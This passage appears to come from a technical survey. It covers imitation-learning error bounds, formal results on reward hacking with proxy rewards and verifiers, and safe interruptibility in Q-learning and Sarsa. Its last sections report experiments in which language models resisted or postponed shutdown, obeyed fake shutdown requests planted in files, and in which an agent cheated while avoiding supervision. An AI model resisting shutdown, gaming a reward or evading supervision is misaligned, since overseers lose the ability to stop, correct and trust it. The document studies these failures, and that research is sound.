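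Chunking makes imitation worse in an unstable environment, as Zhang and colleagues found with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Only different recordings can help there, so they add random noise to the actions the robot carries out but record the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert corrects small deviations. If half the recordings are noisy and the dynamics are smooth, the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. On HalfCheetah, this method worked about as well as DAgger. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for experts whose states are already spread out enough. Adding noise is awkward in safety-critical tasks. In driving, for example, someone would have to jolt the steering while the expert drives near a hazard.

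Experiments support chunking in practice but point to different reasons why it works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested chunking on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, where it raised the success rate from 69 to 89 percent. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, reached 94 percent. The researchers argue that older observations help because the robot had had less time to stray from the expert's path when they were made. But on a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, chunking did much better than delayed observations (75 against 52 percent).

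Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, for a class of smooth environments, chunks or delays of *k* steps reduce the worst-case factor from 2^*H* to about (*k*+1)^(*H*/*k*). With *H* = 200 and *k* = 20, the factor falls from about 10^60 to 10^13, which still leaves the bound vacuous for any realistic copying error.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think that chunking mainly makes up for missing memory. People pause while they work, and a policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been waiting. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with programs that used only what the policy could see, chunks stopped helping in all four simulated tasks. Compounding error mattered mainly when data were scarce. For example, with 100 demonstrations of a furniture assembly task, chunks of four actions were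 best even with a programmed expert. But Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between how much the demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped.

The exponential growth is a worst case, and ordinary robots may never come close to it. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the clone's loss didn't grow with the horizon. But a designer who has only recordings of the expert can't rule out the worst case.

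These experiments also measured task completion, not safety, and chunking makes robots less safe in a way that success rates may not show. A chunk can last up to a second, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 10 metres without reacting to anything. Longer memory may let policies react sooner without succeeding less often. With 1,000 demonstrations of the assembly task, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned within four steps succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy that saw two frames.

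### Imitating text

Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their continuous-action setting with the imitation of discrete tokens. Language models belong to the more favourable discrete case. They are first trained by behaviour cloning with the log loss on text that people have written. A predicted token can be exactly right, so the argument that counts mistakes applies, and errors compound polynomially at worst. In small text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of length, although the results were less clear-cut than for their simulated robot.

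The best version of the bound doesn't apply, however, because it requires a deterministic expert, and people can continue the same sentence in many ways. Halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as many demonstrations for a random expert, compared with twice as many for a deterministic one. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

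These bounds also measure only how far a model departs from its demonstrators, so they don't rule out harmful replies if the demonstrators wrote harmful ones. They cover only training by imitation, but methods such as Safe RLHF go on to optimise a learned score, which can reward replies no demonstrator would have written.

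## Reward proxies: safe for a finite list of policies, unsafe for a continuum

A learned score is a proxy reward: designers train the agent on it because they can't write down the reward they really want. Reward hacking occurs when the agent raises the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this a formal definition. A true reward and a proxy are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

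$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where *J* is the expected discounted reward. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no training method can raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, is always unhackable. So is an equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Whether other unhackable proxies exist depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

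### Three options and a coin flip

Suppose an agent chooses once among three options.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best option | 3 | 3 |
| Middle option | 2 | 1 |
| Worst option | 0 | 0 |
| Best or worst, by coin flip | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the three pure options correctly, so it is unhackable as long as the agent must pick one of them. If the agent may flip a coin between the best and worst options, the proxy scores the coin flip above the middle option (1.5 against 1), even though the coin flip has a lower true reward (1.5 against 2).

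For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Such a proxy may give two unequal policies the same value, but it never reverses their order. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

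*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If one of the two scores higher on the true reward, a non-trivial proxy either puts them in the same order, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the order, which makes it hackable.

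The finite result also has limited practical use. It shows that a good proxy exists, but the proof constructs one from the true reward, which the designers don't have.

### Why a continuum is different

As in the linear program for CMDPs, expected reward is a weighted sum of the visit counts. A reward function is a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. For the three options, the policies form a triangle with the pure options at its corners. Each policy inside the triangle lies on one line of policies with the same true reward and another of policies with the same proxy reward. If the lines cross, some policies between them have a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the policy where they cross. The lines coincide only if the two reward directions are opposite or the same, and if they are the same, the rewards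 are equivalent.

Three corners alone constrain the proxy much less. The proxy's direction can turn somewhat before the ranking of any two corners reverses, and at the angle where two of them tie, the proxy is of the kind that the finite theorem shows to exist.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities stays in the set. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open region. The cleaning robot's good proxy fails there too. It scores cleaning only the attic (1 on both measures) higher than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time (0.5 on the proxy, 1.5 on the true reward).

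Considering only good policies doesn't solve the problem. A policy that chooses the best of the three options 94 percent of the time and the worst otherwise scores 2.82 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that chooses the best 88 percent of the time and the middle otherwise scores 2.76 on the proxy but 2.88 on the true reward. The proxy still ranks the two policies in the wrong order, although following it now loses only 0.06. The definition ignores the size of the loss, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict.

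An infinite set of policies without an open region can be safe or unsafe. Suppose the agent may take the best option or any mixture of the other two. A proxy that scores the three options 3, 0 and 0 is unhackable, because every mixture scores 0, below the best option.

This matters for neural networks, which have far fewer parameters than there are states. The policies a network can represent usually form a thin surface that contains no open region, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result by comparing gradients. Its proof is also only for finite MDPs, but the basic step applies to network parameters too. Unless the gradients of the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, or one of them is zero, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers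 the true reward.

### Does training find the disagreement?

Hackability means only that a bad change of policy exists. Skalse and colleagues note that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. If an agent starts by choosing each of the three options with equal probability and follows the proxy's gradient upward, its true reward rises from 1.67 to 3, and it never swaps the middle option for the coin flip.

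In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies with increasing force in gridworlds and other small MDPs with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In their geometric explanation, the policy first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible visit counts, it has to turn and follow the edge, which may reduce the true reward.

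If designers know an upper limit θ on the angle, they can stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step can't lower the true reward as long as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in visit counts is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. For the three options, the angle is about 22 degrees, and the rule allows training to continue to the best option. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the true angle is larger than θ.

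Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for a common way of training language models, in which a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Let *p* be the share of answers accepted and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is *p*(1−*q*). If acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent while *q* rises from 20 to 40 percent, correctness falls from 40 to 36 percent. Under idealised, continuous training, a hackable pair of policies appears along the way exactly when, at some moment,

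$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. In a small simulated task, correctness rose when *q* started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and fell throughout when it started at 50 percent. The reply that training may never reach the disagreement is therefore sometimes right, but it depends on where training starts.

### Low training error and low regret

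Regret is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the agent gets. As with estimated values, if a reward model is off by at most *e* everywhere, the policy that maximises the modelled reward has regret of at most 2*e*/(1−γ). However, training measures the average error rather than the maximum error this bound requires.

In a small table, a low average error is enough to guarantee low regret. If the training data contain each of six entries equally often and the average error is 0.001, no single error can exceed 0.006, so at γ = 0.9 the regret is at most 0.12. With a million equally common entries, a single error could be as large as 1,000, so the bound is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any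 fixed error, some realistic data distributions still permit high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

*STARC* (2023) presents a better way to measure the error between two known rewards, using a family of distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use is one of these distances. But computing them requires the true reward, or at least a way to estimate it.

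Choosing among a few samples can also lead to high regret. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* replies and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen reply beats an ordinary one with probability *n*/(*n*+1), as judged by the reward model, while worst-case regret can grow with the square root of *n*. Going from 4 samples to 64 raises that probability from 80 to 98 percent and can quadruple the worst-case regret.

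### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars drive as people do. An agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore assume only that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward in the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They count a policy as hacking if it optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy does, which is a weaker standard than never reversing any pair. They then prove that

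$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here Δ is the gain over the reference policy, and σ is a reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the two policies' visit counts differ, and it grows quickly when the new policy does things the reference policy rarely does. Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bound is −0.34, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and get a tighter bound, 0.90 instead of 0.63 in the first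 case.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions for simplicity, but they say the result extends easily to infinite ones. It still requires that the new policy never do anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability, so a reference driver who always picks one exact steering angle rules out every other angle. The designers also have to know *r*, and in large environments they need a neural network to estimate χ².

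The table gives the true reward each method achieved at its best penalty strength in three of the tests. For the language model, a larger reward model substituted for the true reward.

| Training on the proxy | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
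| χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Language models are usually trained with a KL penalty on actions. This penalty did little for insulin dosing because slightly smaller doses at each step together lead to very different glucose levels. When a language model writes a single reply, penalising actions and penalising visit counts are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

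Even for single replies, a KL penalty can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one reply by a million points, and the reference model writes that reply once in a billion attempts. A policy that writes it once in 100,000 attempts raises the average proxy reward by 10, with a KL divergence below 0.0001. The χ² divergence is about 0.1, over a thousand times larger. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a weak enough KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models whose errors looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors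 are independent.

The reference policy may itself be untrustworthy. For language models it is usually an imitator of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that staying close to an imitator doesn't mean staying close to the people. If people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the people. The paper proves that the problem persists for an ideal Bayesian imitator, however much data it has. In a situation without precedent, such an imitator can't rule out that people would start doing something simple, and maximising reward is simple to describe. Nobody can build this ideal imitator, but when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a real language model, the agent exploited the same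 failure to rule out simple behaviour.

Some developers now leave the KL penalty out altogether, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Verifiers, shared parameters and audits

When a verifier only accepts or rejects answers and a KL penalty discourages divergence from the original model, the optimal policy in theory multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. If the original model gave the right answer four times as often as a wrong one that the verifier also accepts, the ratio stays at four to one.

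Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether ordinary training behaves like this. They trained a small transformer and a tabular policy, which has separate parameters for each problem, on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, 12.8 percent of the transformer's accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the figure ended at 16 percent, with large differences between runs, and when the learning rate was also tripled, it rose by 60 percentage points on average. The tabular policy's results hardly depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

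The difference comes from the transformer's shared parameters. When a wrong answer is accepted on one problem, it tends to become more likely on the others too, and when it is rejected, it tends to become less likely.

Moya and colleagues found a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a language model on equal numbers of correct answers and answers that only fooled the verifier, then trained it on the verifier's reward. After this training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct.

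They also prove that no method relying only on the verifier and the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the record would look the same if the correct answers and the accepted errors were swapped. This rules out regularisation as a general fix. The result is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, which assumes a known correlation with the true reward that can't be obtained from the verifier.

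People can supply such information by checking some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use these audits to push training away from the errors found, without changing the growth in acceptance. Their proof requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model might produce. In the experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2 percent.

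## Safe interruption: a theorem about Q-learning, tried on deep networks and language models

Audits correct an agent's training after the fact, but operators also need to stop agents mid-task, and an agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses reward whenever this happens, so it learns to stay indoors. The same incentive could teach a robot to disable its off switch.

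Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning avoids this problem in a finite MDP. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, doesn't avoid it, but changing one term in its update rule fixes that.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Their proof treats an interruption as something that happens to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts. *I*(*s*) is the probability that the scheme calls for an interruption in state *s*, for example because someone has pressed a button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does instead of its own choice, such as standing still. Finally, $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys the signal at step *t*. If the agent's own policy is π, the policy it actually follows is

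$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step *t*, including interruptions. $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy from then on and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of π, both calculated as if there will be no further interruptions. However often an operator has stopped the agent, it must still learn to act as though it won't be interrupted again. The definition concerns only what the agent learns, since the scheme stops the agent by overriding its action.

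### One term in the update rule

Suppose a robot can reach a loading bay through a corridor, for a reward of 7, or by a detour, for a reward of 5. On half of its trips through the corridor, an operator halts the robot to let workers pass, and it earns nothing.

After each step, Q-learning adjusts the entry for the state *s* and action *a* it has just tried, using the reward *r* and the next state *s*′:

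$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Sarsa replaces the maximum with *Q*(*s*′,*a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent really takes next. In the corridor, the table has an entry of 7 for "go on" and an entry of 0 for "halt". If we ignore discounting, the algorithms learn these values for entering the corridor:

| Algorithm | Entry used for the next step | Learned value of the corridor | Choice |
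|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest one | 7 | Corridor |
| Sarsa | The one for the action carried out | 3.5 | Detour |
| Safe Sarsa | One for an action drawn from the robot's own policy | 7 | Corridor |

Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour actually carried out, including any halts. Q-learning is off-policy, so it learns the value of the best behaviour, whoever was in control during data collection. Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, uses the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had intervened.

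Because the Q-learning robot is indifferent to interruption, it keeps entering the corridor and earns an average reward of 3.5, when the detour would have earned it 5.

The result also depends on the program recording the action as "halt" when the operator halts the robot. If it instead records "go on", the action the robot proposed, the entry for "go on" drops to 3.5 and the Q-learning robot takes the detour too.

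### What the proof requires

The theorem assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge in a finite MDP, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that every state can be reached from every other. The warehouse robot fails this last condition unless someone picks it up after a fall. The agent's random exploration must decrease to zero, but slowly enough that it still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

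Interruptions interfere with this exploration. If the operator halts the robot on every visit to the corridor, the robot never finds out what lies beyond, so $\theta_t$ must stay below 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough for the agent, after *n* visits to a state, to explore with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and ignore a stop signal with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where *c* and *c*′ are at most 1. With *m* actions, the chance of exploring a particular one is then at least *cc*′/(*mn*) per visit. The sum of these chances over all visits is infinite, but it grows very slowly. If a state has four actions, someone presses the button on every visit, and both constants are 1, an action that neither the current estimates nor the interruption policy favours will come up on average about 3.6 times in the first million visits.

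Another permitted schedule uses the logarithm of the total number of steps. With its constant set to 1, the agent still ignores 7 percent of stop signals after a million steps. The guarantee therefore covers an agent that sometimes doesn't stop, most often early in training, when it is least competent. An operator who needs every stop to work can't rely on the guarantee in its current form.

The theorem matters only for agents that keep learning while people supervise them, because interrupting an agent after learning has ended doesn't change its policy.

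Safe interruptibility doesn't require a finite model. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, time-averaged version for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself.

### Values that grow without limit

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that values are stored in a table. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows what can go wrong without one, using a two-state example that can be checked by hand. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. A single parameter *w* replaces the two table entries, giving state 1 the value *w* and state 2 the value 2*w*.

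With γ = 0.99, an update in state 1 moves its value from *w* towards 0.99 × 2*w* = 1.98*w*. At a step size of 0.1, this makes *w* 9.8 percent larger, and a hundred such updates make it more than ten thousand times larger. An update in state 2 moves its value from 2*w* towards 1.98*w*, which shrinks *w* by 0.4 percent. An agent left to itself stays in state 2, so the data it collects shrink *w* towards zero. But if more than about 4 percent of the data come from state 1, *w* grows without limit. A table would learn the right values from any mix of data that keeps including both states.

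The computer scientist Leemon Baird published the classic counterexample in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star of six states, in which five outer states lead to a central one. Q-learning with a linear formula for the values diverges on this example when the data cover all the states equally. The failure comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another) and off-policy data, a combination known as the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning has all three.

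Divergence isn't inevitable. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) reports experiments in which neural networks converged when tested on Baird's example, as did the linear formula once a normalisation step was added before it. But the theorem doesn't cover a neural network even when it converges.

Even convergence wouldn't restore the guarantee. Halting the robot in the corridor changes how often each state appears in the data. Visiting a state less often only slows the learning of its value in a table, but it also changes which states a network fits well if the network can't fit them all exactly. Interruptions can therefore change the network's value estimates for places where no one has ever interrupted the robot.

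The usual advice for avoiding divergence is to learn on-policy, but ordinary on-policy learning is the kind that takes the detour. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites the deadly triad as a reason to prefer on-policy learning, although it adds that on-policy training can diverge as well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the simplest method for learning a policy's value does converge with a linear formula and on-policy data. A possible alternative, Safe Sarsa, brings back the mismatch behind Baird's example, because it estimates the value of the uninterrupted policy from data that the interrupted policy produced.

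### When another agent's interruptions change the task

The theorem also assumes that the agent is the only learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car, Adam, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when the car behind is very close, because he fears a collision. The rear car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this.

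The reason is that one agent's interruptions are part of the other agent's environment. Suppose two robots earn 10 for lifting a crate together, and either can earn 6 by working alone. If an operator halts one of them half the time, the other robot's learned value for lifting averages 5, so it learns to work alone. Q-learning's maximum doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the robot's own actions.

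El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with a weaker one. The agents must still explore everything and, given the current values, state and actions, the way they update their values must not depend on the interruptions. The definition doesn't require them to learn the best behaviour, which several agents learning together often fail to do anyway. Agents that see one another's actions can meet it with Q-learning, because "lift while the other lifts" then has its own entry and keeps its value of 10. Agents that see only their own actions can fail to meet it even in a game with a single state.

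El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that if these agents can detect interruptions, removing the affected observations solves the problem. Orseau and Armstrong warn, however, that deleting interrupted histories can itself introduce a bias. For example, if an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to hit someone, and the developers delete those runs, the remaining data make a reckless route look safe.

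### Tests on small agents

Leike and colleagues included an off-switch test in their gridworlds. The agent must pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the end of the run. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but that makes its path longer. They trained two deep-learning agents, each with a network of two hidden layers of 100 units. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not press it, which is what the theorem would imply for Q-learning with a table.

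This is encouraging, but Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow first. They made it learn from the action actually carried out during an interruption, not the one it had proposed. They also switched off multi-step learning, a standard feature, because it makes Rainbow partly on-policy. Training lasted a million steps, with exploration falling to 1 percent, so the results can't show what happens in the limit. To reduce variance, they discarded the worst quarter of their runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, and any Rainbow runs in which the values diverged could have been among those discarded.

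In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Richard Möhn trained both algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart, using a linear formula for the values. An interruption ended the run whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Möhn first concluded that interruptions clearly pushed both learners to the left, but that notebook now carries a notice that its conclusions don't appear to hold up. In a revised version with ten times as much data, interruptions moved the cart's average position from −0.06 to −0.12 under Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning. Möhn mostly declines to draw conclusions from these results and lists open questions instead. Even clear results wouldn't have tested the theorem, because ending a run with no further reward is an event in the environment, not a change of policy, and the interruption happened every time the cart crossed the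 limit.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the equation it solves in the limit. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt's version of the modified Sarsa counts as on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning. Q-learning's equation contains no term for what happens to an action after the agent chooses it, so its solution is the same with or without an override, even if the override depends on the whole policy. The convergence proofs again cover only tabular learning, and they require the agent to try every action infinitely often despite the overrides, which ordinary random exploration doesn't ensure.

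They trained four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld, on a smaller version of Leike and colleagues' whisky gridworld, and on a new task. In the whisky gridworld, a drink on the way to the goal earns a small reward but makes most later moves random. The new task has a flawed reward, so cheating earns more (3) than honest work (2). Before the agent acts, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the run, with a penalty of 3, if the simulated agent cheats. The agent can also choose to work in an unsupervised simulation for less reward.

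| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Supervised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Cheats and gets caught |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes | Cheats and gets caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Avoids supervision |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Honest in simulation, cheats in reality |

Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward, found the solution with the highest reward, which was also the most worrying. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their cheating is visible and so reveals the flaw. The drawback, shown in the whisky column, is that an algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to its own controls, unless the designers make it treat that damage as part of the environment.

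### Shutdown as a message

Developers train language-model agents mostly with policy-gradient methods, which run the model, score the results and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These methods are on-policy and keep no table of values. Leike and colleagues say that they, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be fixed. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can easily be fixed. DReST, a training method meant to make agents indifferent to when they are shut down, addresses the problem through the reward instead.

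A language model also usually receives a shutdown instruction as text. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, code outside the learned policy receives the stop signal and overrides the action. A text message announcing a shutdown is only an observation, and the learned policy determines the response, so the compliance that the theorem assumes is not guaranteed. A language model that resists shutdown therefore doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem's premises don't hold for it.

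Some language models do resist shutdown. In an experiment for Palisade Research, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

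Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, put this down to unclear instructions. The user had asked for the maths problems to be finished, and shutdown made that impossible. They rebuilt the environment and applied a stricter standard, counting anything except an immediate use of the command as failure to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in these shares of 1,000 runs each:

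| Instructions | Complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Warned that shutdown might come and told to allow it | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Under the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this environment gives little evidence of a drive to survive, but they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their environment.

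One commenter on their post objected that protecting a task from interruption is exactly the reasoning people worry about, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. Theorems that predict shutdown avoidance formalise a similar idea. On this view, adding an instruction for each bad behaviour won't keep up with more capable models. One of the researchers replied that the problem becomes much more manageable if developers can state overriding constraints in plain language and get models to follow them.

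The dispute over motives matters less for safe interruptibility than it seems. The Sarsa robot takes the detour because halting reduces its reward, not because it has a drive to survive, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda give a similar explanation for the language models. Their clearer instructions work by changing the task so that stopping counts as success. This may be a good way to get compliance, but it relies on the model following the new instruction and doesn't make the model indifferent to interruption.

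Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm and covered a single task, and that only one model still had a substantial problem after the instructions were improved. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of tasks. They insert a shutdown request into a recorded session and ask the model to continue from there. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming and command-line tasks and a collection of real developers' conversations. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. Across all models, between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of responses failed to comply, depending on the type of session.

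They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake request in files or query results that the model read. On the command-line tasks, the results were:

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
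| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify requests, models that reliably obeyed genuine ones tended to obey fake ones too. Orseau and Armstrong had anticipated a digitally signed stop message, but in their scheme the program acts on it automatically, whereas here the model still decides whether to comply. In the developers' conversations, 61 percent of noncompliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models cited unfinished work. Kimi, for example, postponed a verified shutdown because it had completed a fix but not yet submitted it.

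These rates may be lower than those in ordinary use, because the models under evaluation may have noticed that they were being tested. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark transcripts as almost certainly tests. The developers' conversations looked less artificial.

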